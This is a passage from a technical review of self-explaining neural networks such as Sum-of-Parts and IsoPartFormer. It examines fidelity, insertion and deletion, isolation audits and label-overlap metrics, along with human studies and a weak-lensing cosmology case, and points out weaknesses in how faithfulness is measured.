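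Checking sufficiency takes only one extra run, the same one that Camburu and colleagues used to catch handshakes. Checking that the selection contains nothing unnecessary is much harder, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* points out, because any smaller subset might also have been enough, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the selection. Unnecessary words can hide a spurious rule that the model has learned. Suppose that the word "bottle" alone is enough for a positive score on a beer review. A selection of "bottle", "great" and "refreshing" would pass the sufficiency check and look sensible, but it would not show that "bottle" alone was enough.

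So the defence works only for some purposes. If an applicant argues that the listed figures do not justify refusing a loan, a sufficient selection gives both sides specific figures to discuss. If the applicant suspects that the lender's model used their employment status, the selection cannot show whether it did. In the film review, "disappointed" may well be enough on its own for a negative verdict, even though "Iran" produced that verdict. To check for such an influence, an auditor would have to change the suspect feature and rerun the whole model, including the selector.

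Sum-of-Parts has no such verification step. Its training rewards correct predictions from the full photograph, but doesn't require the complete model to propose the same groups or produce the same output when given only the displayed patches.

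## Measuring whether the credited group is what the model used

An auditor can still check a finished model from outside. The simplest checks are to add up the displayed terms, or to blank out parts of the input and record the effect on the output. An auditor can also test the model on data whose relevant features are known, or block information from passing between regions. Sum-of-Parts has undergone most of these tests, and it got a perfect score on one and close to the worst possible score on another.

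### Fidelity

Fidelity measures whether the credits add up to the output. You and colleagues convert the model's class scores and the summed credits to probabilities, then compare the two lists using the KL divergence, which is zero when they match. Every self-attributing network scores zero because its credits are by definition the terms the model sums to produce its output. Among the post-hoc methods on ImageNet, SHAP scored 0.015, LIME 3.87 and FullGrad, which uses gradients, 13.6.

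These nonzero scores mostly reflect whether a method was designed to produce credits that add up to the output, although You et al. treat them as evidence that post-hoc methods are unfaithful. SHAP's credits add up to the output (less a baseline) by design, while a gradient heatmap is not on the scale of class scores. Six of the eleven post-hoc methods also have identical scores, to three decimals, on the cosmological maps and on MultiRC, which suggests a copying error.

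A score of zero, which means perfect fidelity, is also easy to get. The degenerate model that credits its whole output to x₁, with a weight computed from every feature, gets that score.

### Insertion and deletion

The empirical insertion and deletion tests use a trained model, unlike the errors behind the lower bounds. For insertion, the tester starts with a blank image, adds features from the most to the least credited, and plots the predicted probability at each step. A large area under the curve means that the credited features quickly restore the prediction. For deletion, the tester starts with the full image and removes features in the same order, so a small area is better.

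This procedure needs a ranking of single features, but the features within a group are not ranked. You et al. therefore grow all the groups together, in steps of 10% of the features, following the attention scores that formed them. For deletion, they shrink all the groups together. They also divide each probability by the one the model gives for the full input, since some models are more confident than others. On ImageNet, Sum-of-Parts scored 0.930 for insertion and 0.109 for deletion, both the best of fifteen models. The second-best scores were 0.878 for insertion, from the SHAP conversion, and 0.210 for deletion, from XDNN, a network that credits single pixels.

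These scores test the ranking of patches inside the groups. Because all the groups grow together, the scores can't show whether a group with a contribution of 1.3 matters more than one with 0.2.

Sum-of-Parts' average deletion score of 0.109 is also hard to reconcile with the score's definition. You et al. set the score to 1 wherever a model's prediction is wrong. Sum-of-Parts misclassifies 26.7% of the ImageNet-S photographs, and a score of 1 on each of those would alone put the average well above 0.109. Perhaps the test included only photographs that the model classified correctly.

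The choice of filler also affects the scores. When the filler is random colours from the image instead of zeros, Sum-of-Parts and the SHAP conversion practically tie on insertion, at 0.910 and 0.909. BagNet's deletion score improves from 0.595 to 0.228, moving it from thirteenth place to second, although its explanations are the same in both tests.

Deletion has a further bias, which You and colleagues illustrate with a photograph of several flowers. If a model uses only the flower in the upper left, deleting that flower removes its whole prediction. Deleting any one flower has only a small effect on a model that averages over all of them, even though its attributions may reflect its small reliance on each flower just as accurately. The table gives the calculations for five flowers and includes a third model for which any single flower is enough.

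| Model | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses one flower | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Averages over five flowers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Needs any one of five flowers | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the first two rows, every flower has an exact credit, yet the scores differ widely. So insertion has the same bias toward models that use few features. In the third row, no set of credits can be right, because removing one flower doesn't affect the prediction but removing all five changes it completely.

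Sum-of-Parts' results on MultiRC seem to fit the third row. It had the best insertion score of twelve methods (1.018, slightly above its score for the full input) and the worst deletion score (0.949). The Sum-of-Parts paper suggests that the method's groups compensate for one another.

A less accurate model can also do better on such tests. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) describes a predictor for tabular data that adds a local correction to a linear model shared by the whole dataset. Its deletion test measures how steadily the predicted probability falls as features are removed. Dropping the local correction cut accuracy from 89.9% to 76.1% but raised the deletion score from 0.53 to 0.61.

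### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues reduce the idea of a faithful attribution to two conditions that an auditor can check. Both are relative to a stated set of interventions, such as hiding one word. The first is agreement. If Δ is the change in the output that actually follows an intervention, and Δ̂ is the change that the credits imply, then

$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$$

for some stated tolerance ξ. The second condition, validity, requires that the model's training covered the altered inputs.

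In the lender's model described at the start, the history group's credit of 0.12 implies that removing the group will lower the score by 0.12. If the other weight stays fixed, the score falls by 0.12 and the gap is zero. If the weights are recomputed, the score rises by 0.12 and the gap is 0.24. The same display matches the effect of the first intervention but is far off for the second, so a claim of agreement means little unless it specifies the intervention.

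Agreement is also a stricter test than the rank correlation that many papers report. Credits of 1, 2 and 3 have a perfect rank correlation with effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, even though the credits are ten times too large.

Insertion and deletion tests usually have questionable validity because heavily masked inputs can be unlike the training data. Madsen and colleagues avoid this problem in their language model, Steerling-8B, by hiding random tokens throughout training, at rates from 0% to 100%, so that inputs with hidden words resemble its training data. Sum-of-Parts only partly avoids the problem, because its frozen backbone was not trained on masked images.

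### Recovering features known to matter

Researchers who generate synthetic data know which features determine the labels. The switch-feature test checked whether a model recovered one such feature. *InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the gating paper, used a fuller dataset from the OpenXAI benchmark. It has 5,000 samples in five well-separated clusters, 20 features, and a list of the features that determine the label in each cluster. The features are independent of one another, so a model cannot easily predict the right label by using a correlated feature instead.

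Swamy and colleagues report that Feature Gating predicted 89.5% of the labels in this dataset correctly. A model could reach that accuracy with several irrelevant gates open. A recovery score would instead compare the features that passed the gates with the listed ones.

Eisenberg and colleagues did score how well methods recover the relevant features. Their predictor, TICL³, uses a large pre-trained model for tables to find training rows similar to the new input, then fits the local linear correction to those rows. The final coefficients both produce the class scores and serve as the explanation. The four test tasks come from the LSPIN work on stochastic gates, and their relevant features vary between inputs. The researchers told each method how many features to pick, information no real user would have. The recovery scores are F1, which balances missed features against wrong ones.

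| Method | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TICL³ | 0.512 | 0.540 | 0.554 | 0.548 |
| MAPLE, an older local linear model | 0.408 | 0.480 | 0.455 | 0.624 |
| Boosted additive model | 0.439 | 0.361 | 0.494 | 0.541 |
| LIME, explaining the pre-trained model | 0.517 | 0.640 | 0.713 | 0.964 |

TICL³ averaged 0.539, so only about half of its top features were correct. That was the best average among the self-explaining models, though MAPLE did better on E4. LIME and the three other post-hoc methods tested each beat TICL³ on all four tasks.

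LIME's coefficients come closer to the truth even though they play no part in any prediction, because recovery measures how well an explanation matches the process behind the data. If TICL³ gives weight to an irrelevant column, a faithful display has to show that column, which lowers its recovery score. LIME may have done well because the pre-trained model had learned the right features, or because LIME's linear fit smoothed away some of what the model was doing. The test can't separate these two causes. On E4, features outside the official list also help to predict the label, which further complicates the comparison.

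Even TICL³'s coefficients don't show every feature a prediction depends on. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that a feature with a coefficient of zero can still affect which training rows the model retrieves, and so which coefficients it fits.

### The isolation audit

In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested whether the evidence a model credits to a region of an image comes from that region. They mainly tested vision transformers that classify a bird by its parts. Most of these compare regions of the photograph with learned prototypes, so a display might show that a wing resembles a cardinal's wing. The models take the evidence for the wing from the vectors at the wing's position, but attention has already mixed information from the rest of the picture into those vectors.

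To isolate a region, Tomczyk and colleagues pass only its own patches through the network, along with the few extra vectors that a transformer uses to summarize an image. They delete all the other patches from the sequence. The audit has three parts:

1. Encode each displayed region in isolation, keep the trained weights and the model's own decision rule, and measure accuracy.
2. Retrain the last four layers and the classifier under isolation, to find out how much accuracy the design can recover.
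3. In the original model, replace regions with the mean colour, a blur or noise, and measure how the credits change.

For the third part, let a_n be the evidence that the model reports for region n in the full image, b_n the evidence it reports for that region when every other region is gone, and r_n the evidence it reports when only region n is gone. Then

$$\text{conflation} = \frac{\sum_n |b_n - a_n|}{\sum_n |a_n|}, \qquad \text{retained evidence} = \frac{\sum_n |r_n|}{\sum_n |a_n|}$$

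Suppose a model credits a wing with 4 and a beak with 1. When everything except each part is removed in turn, the credits become 3 and 1.5. They change by 1 and 0.5, so conflation is (1 + 0.5)/5 = 30%. When each part's own pixels are removed instead, the wing still gets 3 and the beak 0.8, so the model retains 3.8/5 = 76% of the evidence.

The two numbers are best read together, because a credit that never changed, regardless of what was in the picture, would have a conflation of zero and retained evidence of 100%.

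The table gives the results for CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. One of the models is a prototype classifier by Zhu and colleagues. The last two columns use the mean colour as filler and cover 200 test images.

| Model | Original accuracy | Regions isolated | Retrained | Conflation | Retained evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 49.0% | 83.7% |
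| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% | 33.9% | 83.7% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 82.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 42.8% | 66.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% | 20.7% | 85.6% |
| Sum-of-Parts | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% | 1.7% | 11.6% |

The part-based models lose between 33 and 82 percentage points of accuracy when their regions cannot exchange information, and ProtoViT falls almost to chance. The regions ProtoViT displays cover only 16% of the image, and encoding them together as one region still gives only 22.3% accuracy, so most of its evidence lies outside the regions it displays.

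These drops in accuracy overstate the leakage to some degree, because a model trained on whole images may do badly on fragments just because they are unfamiliar. This is the same validity problem as before, and Tomczyk and colleagues ran several controls for it. Passing the whole image through as one isolated region reproduced the original accuracy almost exactly for most of the models, so the procedure itself does not lower their accuracy. But cutting the same patches into five compact chunks, without regard to the model's own regions, lowered the accuracy of Zhu and colleagues' model to 64.3%, not far above the 56.6% in the table. Tomczyk and colleagues warn against treating the size of a drop as the share of the decision that leaks.

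Retraining deals with the unfamiliarity, but it produces a different model. PDiscoFormer regains 29 of its 33 lost points, so its design can work well from isolated parts even if the original trained model did not. ProtoPNet, ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT stay far below their starting points. The most unfavorable result for these models is the retained evidence, which doesn't depend on isolation or retraining. After a part's pixels are removed, the models still give that part between 66% and 86% of its former credit.

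Sum-of-Parts passes this part of the audit easily, losing only five points of accuracy under isolation, and even that loss has a fairly benign explanation. The original model sets the patches outside a group to zero but leaves them in the sequence, where the group's patches can attend to them. Isolation deletes them, which also removes any information in the shape of the zeroed region. Retraining then raises accuracy to 87.9%, above the original model's, which supports the earlier suspicion that a frozen backbone is poorly suited to masked images.

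### How IsoPartFormer keeps its parts apart

Tomczyk and colleagues also propose a model designed to pass their audit. IsoPartFormer first finds the object in the photograph, crops to it, and divides it into six parts. It learns the parts without part labels, by assigning each patch to the nearest of several learned centres. Each part is meant to cover the same region of every bird. The vision transformer then processes each part alone, with its position shifted to the middle of the grid so that its location reveals nothing.

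Every class has a learned prototype for every part. The term that part k adds to the score for class c is

$$z_c^{(k)} = s\, w_k \big(\cos(f_k, P_{ck}) - 1\big)$$

Here f_k is the vector for the part, P_ck is the prototype, s is a learned scale, and w_k is the share of the object that the part covers. The cosine is 1 for a perfect match, so every term is a penalty for mismatch, and the model predicts the class with the smallest total penalty. If s is 20 and a wing covers 30% of the bird, a similarity of 0.9 gives a term of −0.6. A rival species with a similarity of 0.7 gets −1.8, so the wing puts the first species ahead by 1.2. The display shows such differences, measured against the average of the three closest rivals.

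The model adds a similar term for each of the 15 pairs of parts, computed from only those two parts. These terms raise accuracy by about a point. Blocking attention between the two parts of a pair made almost no difference, so the pair terms seem to register how the two parts look together, with little need for the network to mix them.

This is also a weighted sum, but its weights come from the areas of the parts, whereas Sum-of-Parts uses a learned selector that compares the groups' contents. Once the parts are fixed, nothing outside a part can change its term, so conflation is exactly zero.

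On CUB-200, IsoPartFormer reaches 91.9%, compared with 92.6% for the same model with full attention and 92.1% for an ordinary classifier on the same backbone. That backbone is much larger than the ones in the table above. With a backbone the same size as Sum-of-Parts uses, IsoPartFormer reaches 90.7%. Sum-of-Parts with the larger backbone, retrained under isolation, matches IsoPartFormer's 91.9% on birds but is less accurate on aircraft (87.4% against 91.5%) and cars (91.6% against 93.3%). Sum-of-Parts also needs about six times as much computation.

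The guarantee applies only after the model has drawn the parts, and the model uses the whole image to draw them. Tomczyk and colleagues tested this by replacing the background of each image with that of another photograph. The prediction changed for 21.5% of the images when the model redrew its parts, but for none when the parts were held fixed.

They also tested whether the outlines of the parts are enough to reveal the class, by replacing every pixel of every part with the mean colour and keeping the outlines. The part terms then classified 0.7% of the images correctly, against 0.5% for guessing, while the version with full attention classified 37.5% correctly. This test measures whether the classifier itself reads the label from the shapes, whereas the mask probe by You and colleagues measured whether another network could.

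### What the 0.04 for Sum-of-Parts measures

The last test in the audit comes closest to measuring whether the contributions a model claims for its regions agree with their effects on the prediction. For each image, Tomczyk and colleagues rank the regions by claimed contribution and by the effect of removing them, then compute the correlation between the two rankings. IsoPartFormer scores 0.94, the part-based models score between 0.11 and 0.34, and Sum-of-Parts scores the lowest, at 0.04.

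This result is surprising for a model with so little conflation, and the paper omits details needed to interpret it. It does not specify whether the credit for a group was its weight, its prediction or the product of the two, or whether the model chose new groups and weights after each removal. If the tester dropped a group's term and kept everything else, the effect would equal the contribution, and the correlation would be 1. The correlation of 0.04 must therefore come from some other kind of removal.

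The best clue is in the supplement, which reports that two Sum-of-Parts groups on these images have an average overlap of 0.97 (shared patches divided by patches in either group). Each group covers a fifth of a 32-by-32 grid, or about 205 patches, so a typical group has only about three patches that another lacks. All twenty together cover 21.1% of the image. Blanking one group therefore blanks nearly all of every other group, so the twenty removals have almost the same effect and their ranking mostly reflects noise.

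Tomczyk and colleagues also removed and inserted whole regions in order of claimed contribution and compared the curves with those for a random order. The claimed order improved on the random one by 0.4 points for deletion and 0.8 for insertion in Sum-of-Parts, against 15.7 and 16.7 in IsoPartFormer. The small gain for Sum-of-Parts fits the explanation above, because the order can hardly matter if the first removal takes away nearly everything.

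Overlap between the groups also makes the low conflation of 1.7% less impressive. Tomczyk and colleagues say this figure does not show that the groups explain separate regions, because removing the other groups takes away so little. With the masks fixed, a group's own prediction cannot depend on pixels outside the group, so any conflation would have to come through the weights, which depend on all the groups. When the groups are nearly identical, keeping one keeps almost all the content of the others, so the weights barely change. Distinct groups might give a higher conflation.

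If the generator ran again after each removal, it would have proposed new groups from what was left, and the measured effect would include the evidence in those groups. IsoPartFormer gives some idea of how much this matters, since its correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.62 when it redrew its parts after each removal. Recomputing the weights could distort the measurement further, because sparsemax shifts a removed group's weight to the others. Sparsemax also gives many groups a weight of exactly zero, so those groups can't be ranked against each other.

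The audit may have used a poorly trained version of Sum-of-Parts. It classified only 14.6% of car photographs correctly, and 64.2% after retraining. With the larger backbone it reached 66.4%, while the backbone alone reached 95.1%. The loss on ImageNet-S reported by You and colleagues was 17 points, which is large but much smaller than this. Tomczyk and colleagues used the official code, so the problem is probably that the settings did not suit the new datasets.

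The extreme overlap may have the same cause. Groups from a single attention head tend to be similar, but the model that You and colleagues trained was clearly more accurate with five groups than with two. That would be hard to explain if the groups were nearly identical.

Tomczyk and colleagues are promoting a rival model, and this test suits it. They got the 0.94 by deleting a part's patches from the sequence, which they describe as the exact counterpart of how a part enters their model. Deletion removes the part's own term and its pair terms, and the model averages the remaining pair terms over fewer pairs, so the displayed terms almost entirely determine the effect. A formula based on this predicted the measured effects with a rank correlation of 0.9999. Replacing pixels with the mean colour, which is less tailored to the model's design, gives 0.90.

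Sum-of-Parts scores better on the ordinary pixel tests in the same supplement, with 93.8% against 86.2% for insertion and 16.1% against 17.2% for deletion, where lower is better. Tomczyk and colleagues say these tests favour maps that concentrate on a few sensitive pixels.

Overlap is probably the main cause of the 0.04, because it also accounts for the tiny gains from ordering the groups and for the strong pixel scores. In this trained copy, Sum-of-Parts had found a fifth of the image that mattered a great deal to the prediction, then divided the credit among twenty nearly identical versions of that fifth. A user could learn very little from the differences between them. The same may or may not be true of the models that You and colleagues trained, and measuring the overlap of their groups would be a quick way to find out. Repeating the removals, first with the groups and weights fixed and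 then with them recomputed, would show how much of the 0.04 comes from each.

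## Whether the groups mean something to people

A model can rely on a feature group that people can't name or act on. For example, a viewer may see only a scatter of squares in the 39 patches a model displays, even if the model relies on exactly those patches. But a teacher who reads that a student is likely to fail because of low "proactivity" (how far ahead the student watches lectures, and how long after their release) can name the group and talk to the student about it.

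People can also name groups afterwards. *Sum-of-Parts Models* shows a photograph of a tench in which one group contributes 15% to the prediction "tench". The model produced only the group's mask, and a person described it as containing the fish and a predator.

### Overlap with labelled objects

A common way to score whether a group corresponds to something nameable is intersection over union (IoU):

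$$\text{IoU}(g, \varphi) = \frac{|g \cap \varphi|}{|g \cup \varphi|}$$

Here g is the group and φ is the set of features that annotators marked, such as the outline of a dog. If a beagle covers 60 patches and 30 of a group's 39 patches lie on it, the IoU is 30/(39 + 60 − 30), or 0.43. If all 39 lay on the beagle, the IoU would be 0.65.

CosmoGrid's maps have no annotated objects, so You and colleagues used a rule from cosmologists to score "purity", roughly how often a group matches a known structure. A group counts as a void, a region with little matter, if more than 60% of its pixels are below the average density and its total is too. It counts as a cluster, a dense concentration of matter, if more than 1.5% of its pixels are at least three standard deviations above average.

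| Model | ImageNet-S (IoU) | CosmoGrid (purity) | MultiRC (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.630 | 0.647 | 0.176 |
| FullGrad conversion | 0.511 | 0.529 | 0.107 |
| SHAP conversion | 0.391 | 0.397 | 0.135 |
| RISE conversion | 0.131 | 0.342 | 0.150 |
| FRESH, modified | 0.464 | – | 0.176 |
| BagNet | 0.314 | – | – |

Sum-of-Parts did best on both vision tasks. Its score of 0.630 is surprisingly high for groups of a fixed size, because a group covering a fifth of a photograph can reach that score only if the object covers between about 13% and 32% of it. The score is defined for a single group, so the result may depend on how You et al. combined the scores of up to twenty groups. The appendix gives the formula as one minus the IoU, probably by mistake, since the paper treats higher scores as better.

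The overlap on MultiRC is weak. If annotators had marked a fifth of a passage, picking a fifth of its words at random would give an overlap score of about 0.11.

The purity rule makes it easy for a group to count as a cluster. A CosmoGrid group has about 870 pixels, and only 14 need to be bright, whatever the rest contain. The rule for voids is stricter, and Sum-of-Parts keeps its lead until the 60% threshold is raised to about 80%.

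### Why agreement with labels is not faithfulness

The intersection over union (IoU) between a display and the object in a photograph measures agreement with what people think the model should use. If a classifier recognizes cows by the grass around them, a faithful display would outline the grass and have an IoU near zero with the cow. A program that outlined the animal in every photograph would score close to 1 without any access to the classifier.

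An experiment by Tomczyk and colleagues separates the two properties. They trained two versions of IsoPartFormer, one with attention across the whole image and one with each part isolated. Both versions used the same outlines of the birds' parts, so they matched the birds' anatomy equally well. But the rank correlation between each part's reported contribution and the effect of blanking it was 0.31 with full attention and 0.90 with isolation.

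PDiscoFormer's parts match annotated points on the birds' bodies better than IsoPartFormer's do, but its claimed contributions are much worse at predicting the effect of removing a part. With 16 parts, PDiscoFormer scores 73.4 out of 100 for agreement with the annotated points, compared with 68.6 for IsoPartFormer's 16 sub-parts and 56.8 for the six larger parts that IsoPartFormer uses for classification.

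Labels become useful once other tests have shown that a display is faithful, because an engineer can then judge the model itself by comparing the groups with the labelled objects.

Weiqiu You and colleagues made this kind of comparison to show how Sum-of-Parts could help with debugging. Objects made up 64.9% of the groups when the model classified a photograph correctly and 57.3% when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that relying on objects instead of the background helps the model make correct predictions. That may be true, but a large, clear object is both easier to classify and easier for a group to cover, so the same gap could appear even if the background had no effect. Comparing photographs with objects of similar size would help separate these explanations.

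The gap is also too small to identify individual mistakes, since most groups were objects even when the prediction was wrong.

### What people like and what they can predict

Swamy and colleagues asked 56 teachers to rate explanations from four models. The teachers saw predictions for four students on the signal processing course, each with a short text and a graph. They scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on five criteria and ranked the criteria by importance. These rankings determined the weights in the overall score.

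| Criterion | Feature Gating | Group Routing | Self-explaining network | Neural additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.88 | 3.53 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.78 | 3.36 | 3.64 | 3.28 |
| Actionability | 3.77 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 3.08 |
| Completeness | 3.67 | 3.10 | 3.76 | 3.18 |
| Conciseness | 3.68 | 3.72 | 2.82 | 3.13 |
| Overall | 3.78 | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.20 |

Swamy and colleagues caution that their presentation choices may have influenced the ratings. For one student, Feature Gating's display had two features, each with a simple graph over time, while the self-explaining network's display had 180 weekly measurements, repeated for five concepts with names like "Concept 3". The study is good evidence that teachers prefer a short list of familiar features, but it can't separate the effect of the models from the effect of how the researchers displayed them.

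The trust ratings are harder to use. Teachers did not know whether the students had passed or how accurate the models were, so they could not tell whether a model deserved their trust. The text beside the Feature Gating display also said that the model had used only the listed features, which does not account for the selector.

*HIVE* (2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation, including BagNet's, on nearly 1,000 people. In the agreement task, participants judged whether a prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they used explanations for several classes to pick the correct class. The explanations increased trust even when the model was wrong, and participants could not use them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

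You et al. ran a distinction task with 100 photographs, each shown to three online workers. The workers saw the groups for four classes and had to choose one class. The results were too uncertain to show which method did best, though You et al. consider the Sum-of-Parts groups distinctive enough to be meaningful. They describe the task as guessing the model's prediction, but workers were told to choose the class they thought was correct. A worker who recognized the object might be able to do that without learning anything about the model.

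Tomczyk and colleagues ran a pilot with 33 people, who each did 12 trials of both tasks on photographs of birds. Every percentage in the table comes from 99 answers. Guessing would give about 25% in the first two columns and 50% in the last. Grad-CAM is a post-hoc heatmap.

| Method | Chose the true species | Chose the model's prediction | Judged whether the model was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% | 53.4% |
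| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% | 64.6% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% | 50.8% |

The only significant difference was between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer in the first column (p = 0.02), and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for the six comparisons that Tomczyk and colleagues tested. Grad-CAM, which does not guarantee faithfulness, did best at helping people judge whether a prediction was correct.

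The second column counts how often participants chose the same species as the model. It comes closest to measuring whether people can predict the model, and Tomczyk and colleagues take it as a sign that faithful explanations make decisions easier to anticipate. But they had asked participants to choose the true species, rather than to predict the model's choice, and had warned them that the model could be wrong. ProtoViT came second, just five answers behind, although its accuracy had fallen almost to chance in the isolation audit.

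HIVE's design has critics too. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people's ratings of vague qualities vary too much to be reliable. It also points out that HIVE sorts a model's prototypes by class and hides how strongly each one matched. Many of these models add up matches across classes, so people can hardly be expected to predict the result without seeing the match scores.

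A more direct test would be to have people predict what the model will do when part of an input is changed. Tomczyk and colleagues already have 1,040 suitable edits, each replacing one part of a bird with the same part from another species. Replacing the corresponding term in the displayed sum gave the new decision every time for the isolated model and 84% of the time for the version with full attention. A computer did these sums, and none of the studies above asked people to try.

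### Voids, clusters and the universe

The groups have to meet a higher standard in the cosmology case, because You and colleagues hoped to learn about the universe from them. Matter bends light from distant galaxies and slightly distorts their apparent shapes. Cosmologists can use about 100 million of these shapes to map where the matter is. They want to use the maps to infer Ω_m, the share of the universe's energy that is matter, and σ₈, which describes how unevenly the matter is spread. Neither can be measured directly, so researchers simulate maps with known values and train a network to predict those values from the maps.

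You et al. applied Sum-of-Parts to such a network and labelled its groups with the purity rule. The table gives the average weight of each kind of group.

| Group | Weight for Ω_m | Weight for σ₈ |
|---|---|---|
| Voids | 50.7% | 41.5% |
| Clusters | 34.0% | 28.5% |

Many voids had all the weight in a prediction, while most clusters shared the weight with other groups. You et al. conclude that when the network uses voids or clusters, it relies more on voids, and that it relies more on both structures to predict Ω_m than to predict σ₈.

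The second conclusion may only reflect how many groups the model used. The reported weights seem to be averages over the groups used, and the weights in each prediction sum to one, so the average rises when fewer groups are active. The average weight is about a fifth higher for Ω_m for both kinds of group, as we would expect if the selector used fewer groups to predict it.

A large weight doesn't necessarily mean a large effect. If a void and a cluster share all the weight and both predict an Ω_m of 0.3, giving all the weight to either one leaves the prediction at 0.3. You et al. note that voids cover much more of the sky than clusters, and wonder whether voids' better performance should be surprising.

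The inputs a network relies on also depend on its training data. *Interpreting deep learning models for weak lensing* (2020) used gradients to estimate which pixels mattered to a similar network. With realistic noise, pixels more than three standard deviations above average accounted for 36% to 68% of the total relevance. With the same physics but no noise, a significant fraction came from regions below the average density. You and colleagues consider their result consistent with the low-noise finding and suggest repeating the work with noise added.

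Estimating how much information the maps contain requires a different kind of study. *Cosmological forecasts with the clustering of weak lensing peaks* (2021) calculated that density peaks and voids could each determine four cosmological parameters with about the same precision overall. Combining them only slightly improved the estimates of Ω_m and a quantity related to σ₈, so peaks and voids probably provide much of the same information about these two. The study defined voids differently, so it doesn't contradict the Sum-of-Parts weights. But it shows how a network could rely more on voids even if clusters would have worked almost as well, like the model that keeps one of two laboratories with identical blood tests.

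The weights are therefore evidence about how one network uses simulated maps. Researchers could compare the structures themselves by training separate networks on voids alone and on clusters alone, then comparing the networks' errors.

### Groups that stay the same across inputs

You et al. needed the purity rule because the third Sum-of-Parts group in one map has no particular relation to the third group in another. A user can inspect one prediction, but to learn what the model usually does with voids, someone must first define a void and label the groups.

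Each of IsoPartFormer's parts tends to cover the same region on different birds, so its display can put a bird's wing next to wings from the training photographs. Tomczyk and colleagues scored models on this consistency. IsoPartFormer scored 67.8 out of 100, the next-best model 63.0, and ProtoPNet 2.5.

A model whose parts are easier to name can be slightly less accurate. With three parts, IsoPartFormer classified 92.5% of the birds correctly, but its parts scored only 44.7 for agreement with the annotated anatomy. With eight parts, accuracy was 91.4% and agreement was 68.9. Using twelve lowered accuracy to 90.9% without improving agreement. A fixed set of parts suits birds because they share a body plan. It is less clear what six parts shared across ImageNet classes would mean, since those classes include both grocery stores and cassette players.

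Groups defined by people have names from the start, but someone has to define them, and they may not suit the prediction. Swamy and colleagues accept that a poor grouping can lower accuracy, but argue that in applied settings it isn't worth giving up a useful explanation to get an accurate prediction. Their study gives only limited support for named groups. Group Routing used categories from learning theory, and teachers rated it less actionable than Feature Gating, which listed individual features. A teacher can respond more easily to being told that a student spends too little time on the problems than to a category like "proactivity", though that category may be meaningful to a learning scientist.

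Learned groups can be any combinations of features that help the model, including ones nobody has named. An engineer could ask people to name these groups after training, then give only the names to other people and ask them to mark the regions each name describes in new inputs. If their marks did not match the model's groups, the names would be misleading even if the groups were faithful.
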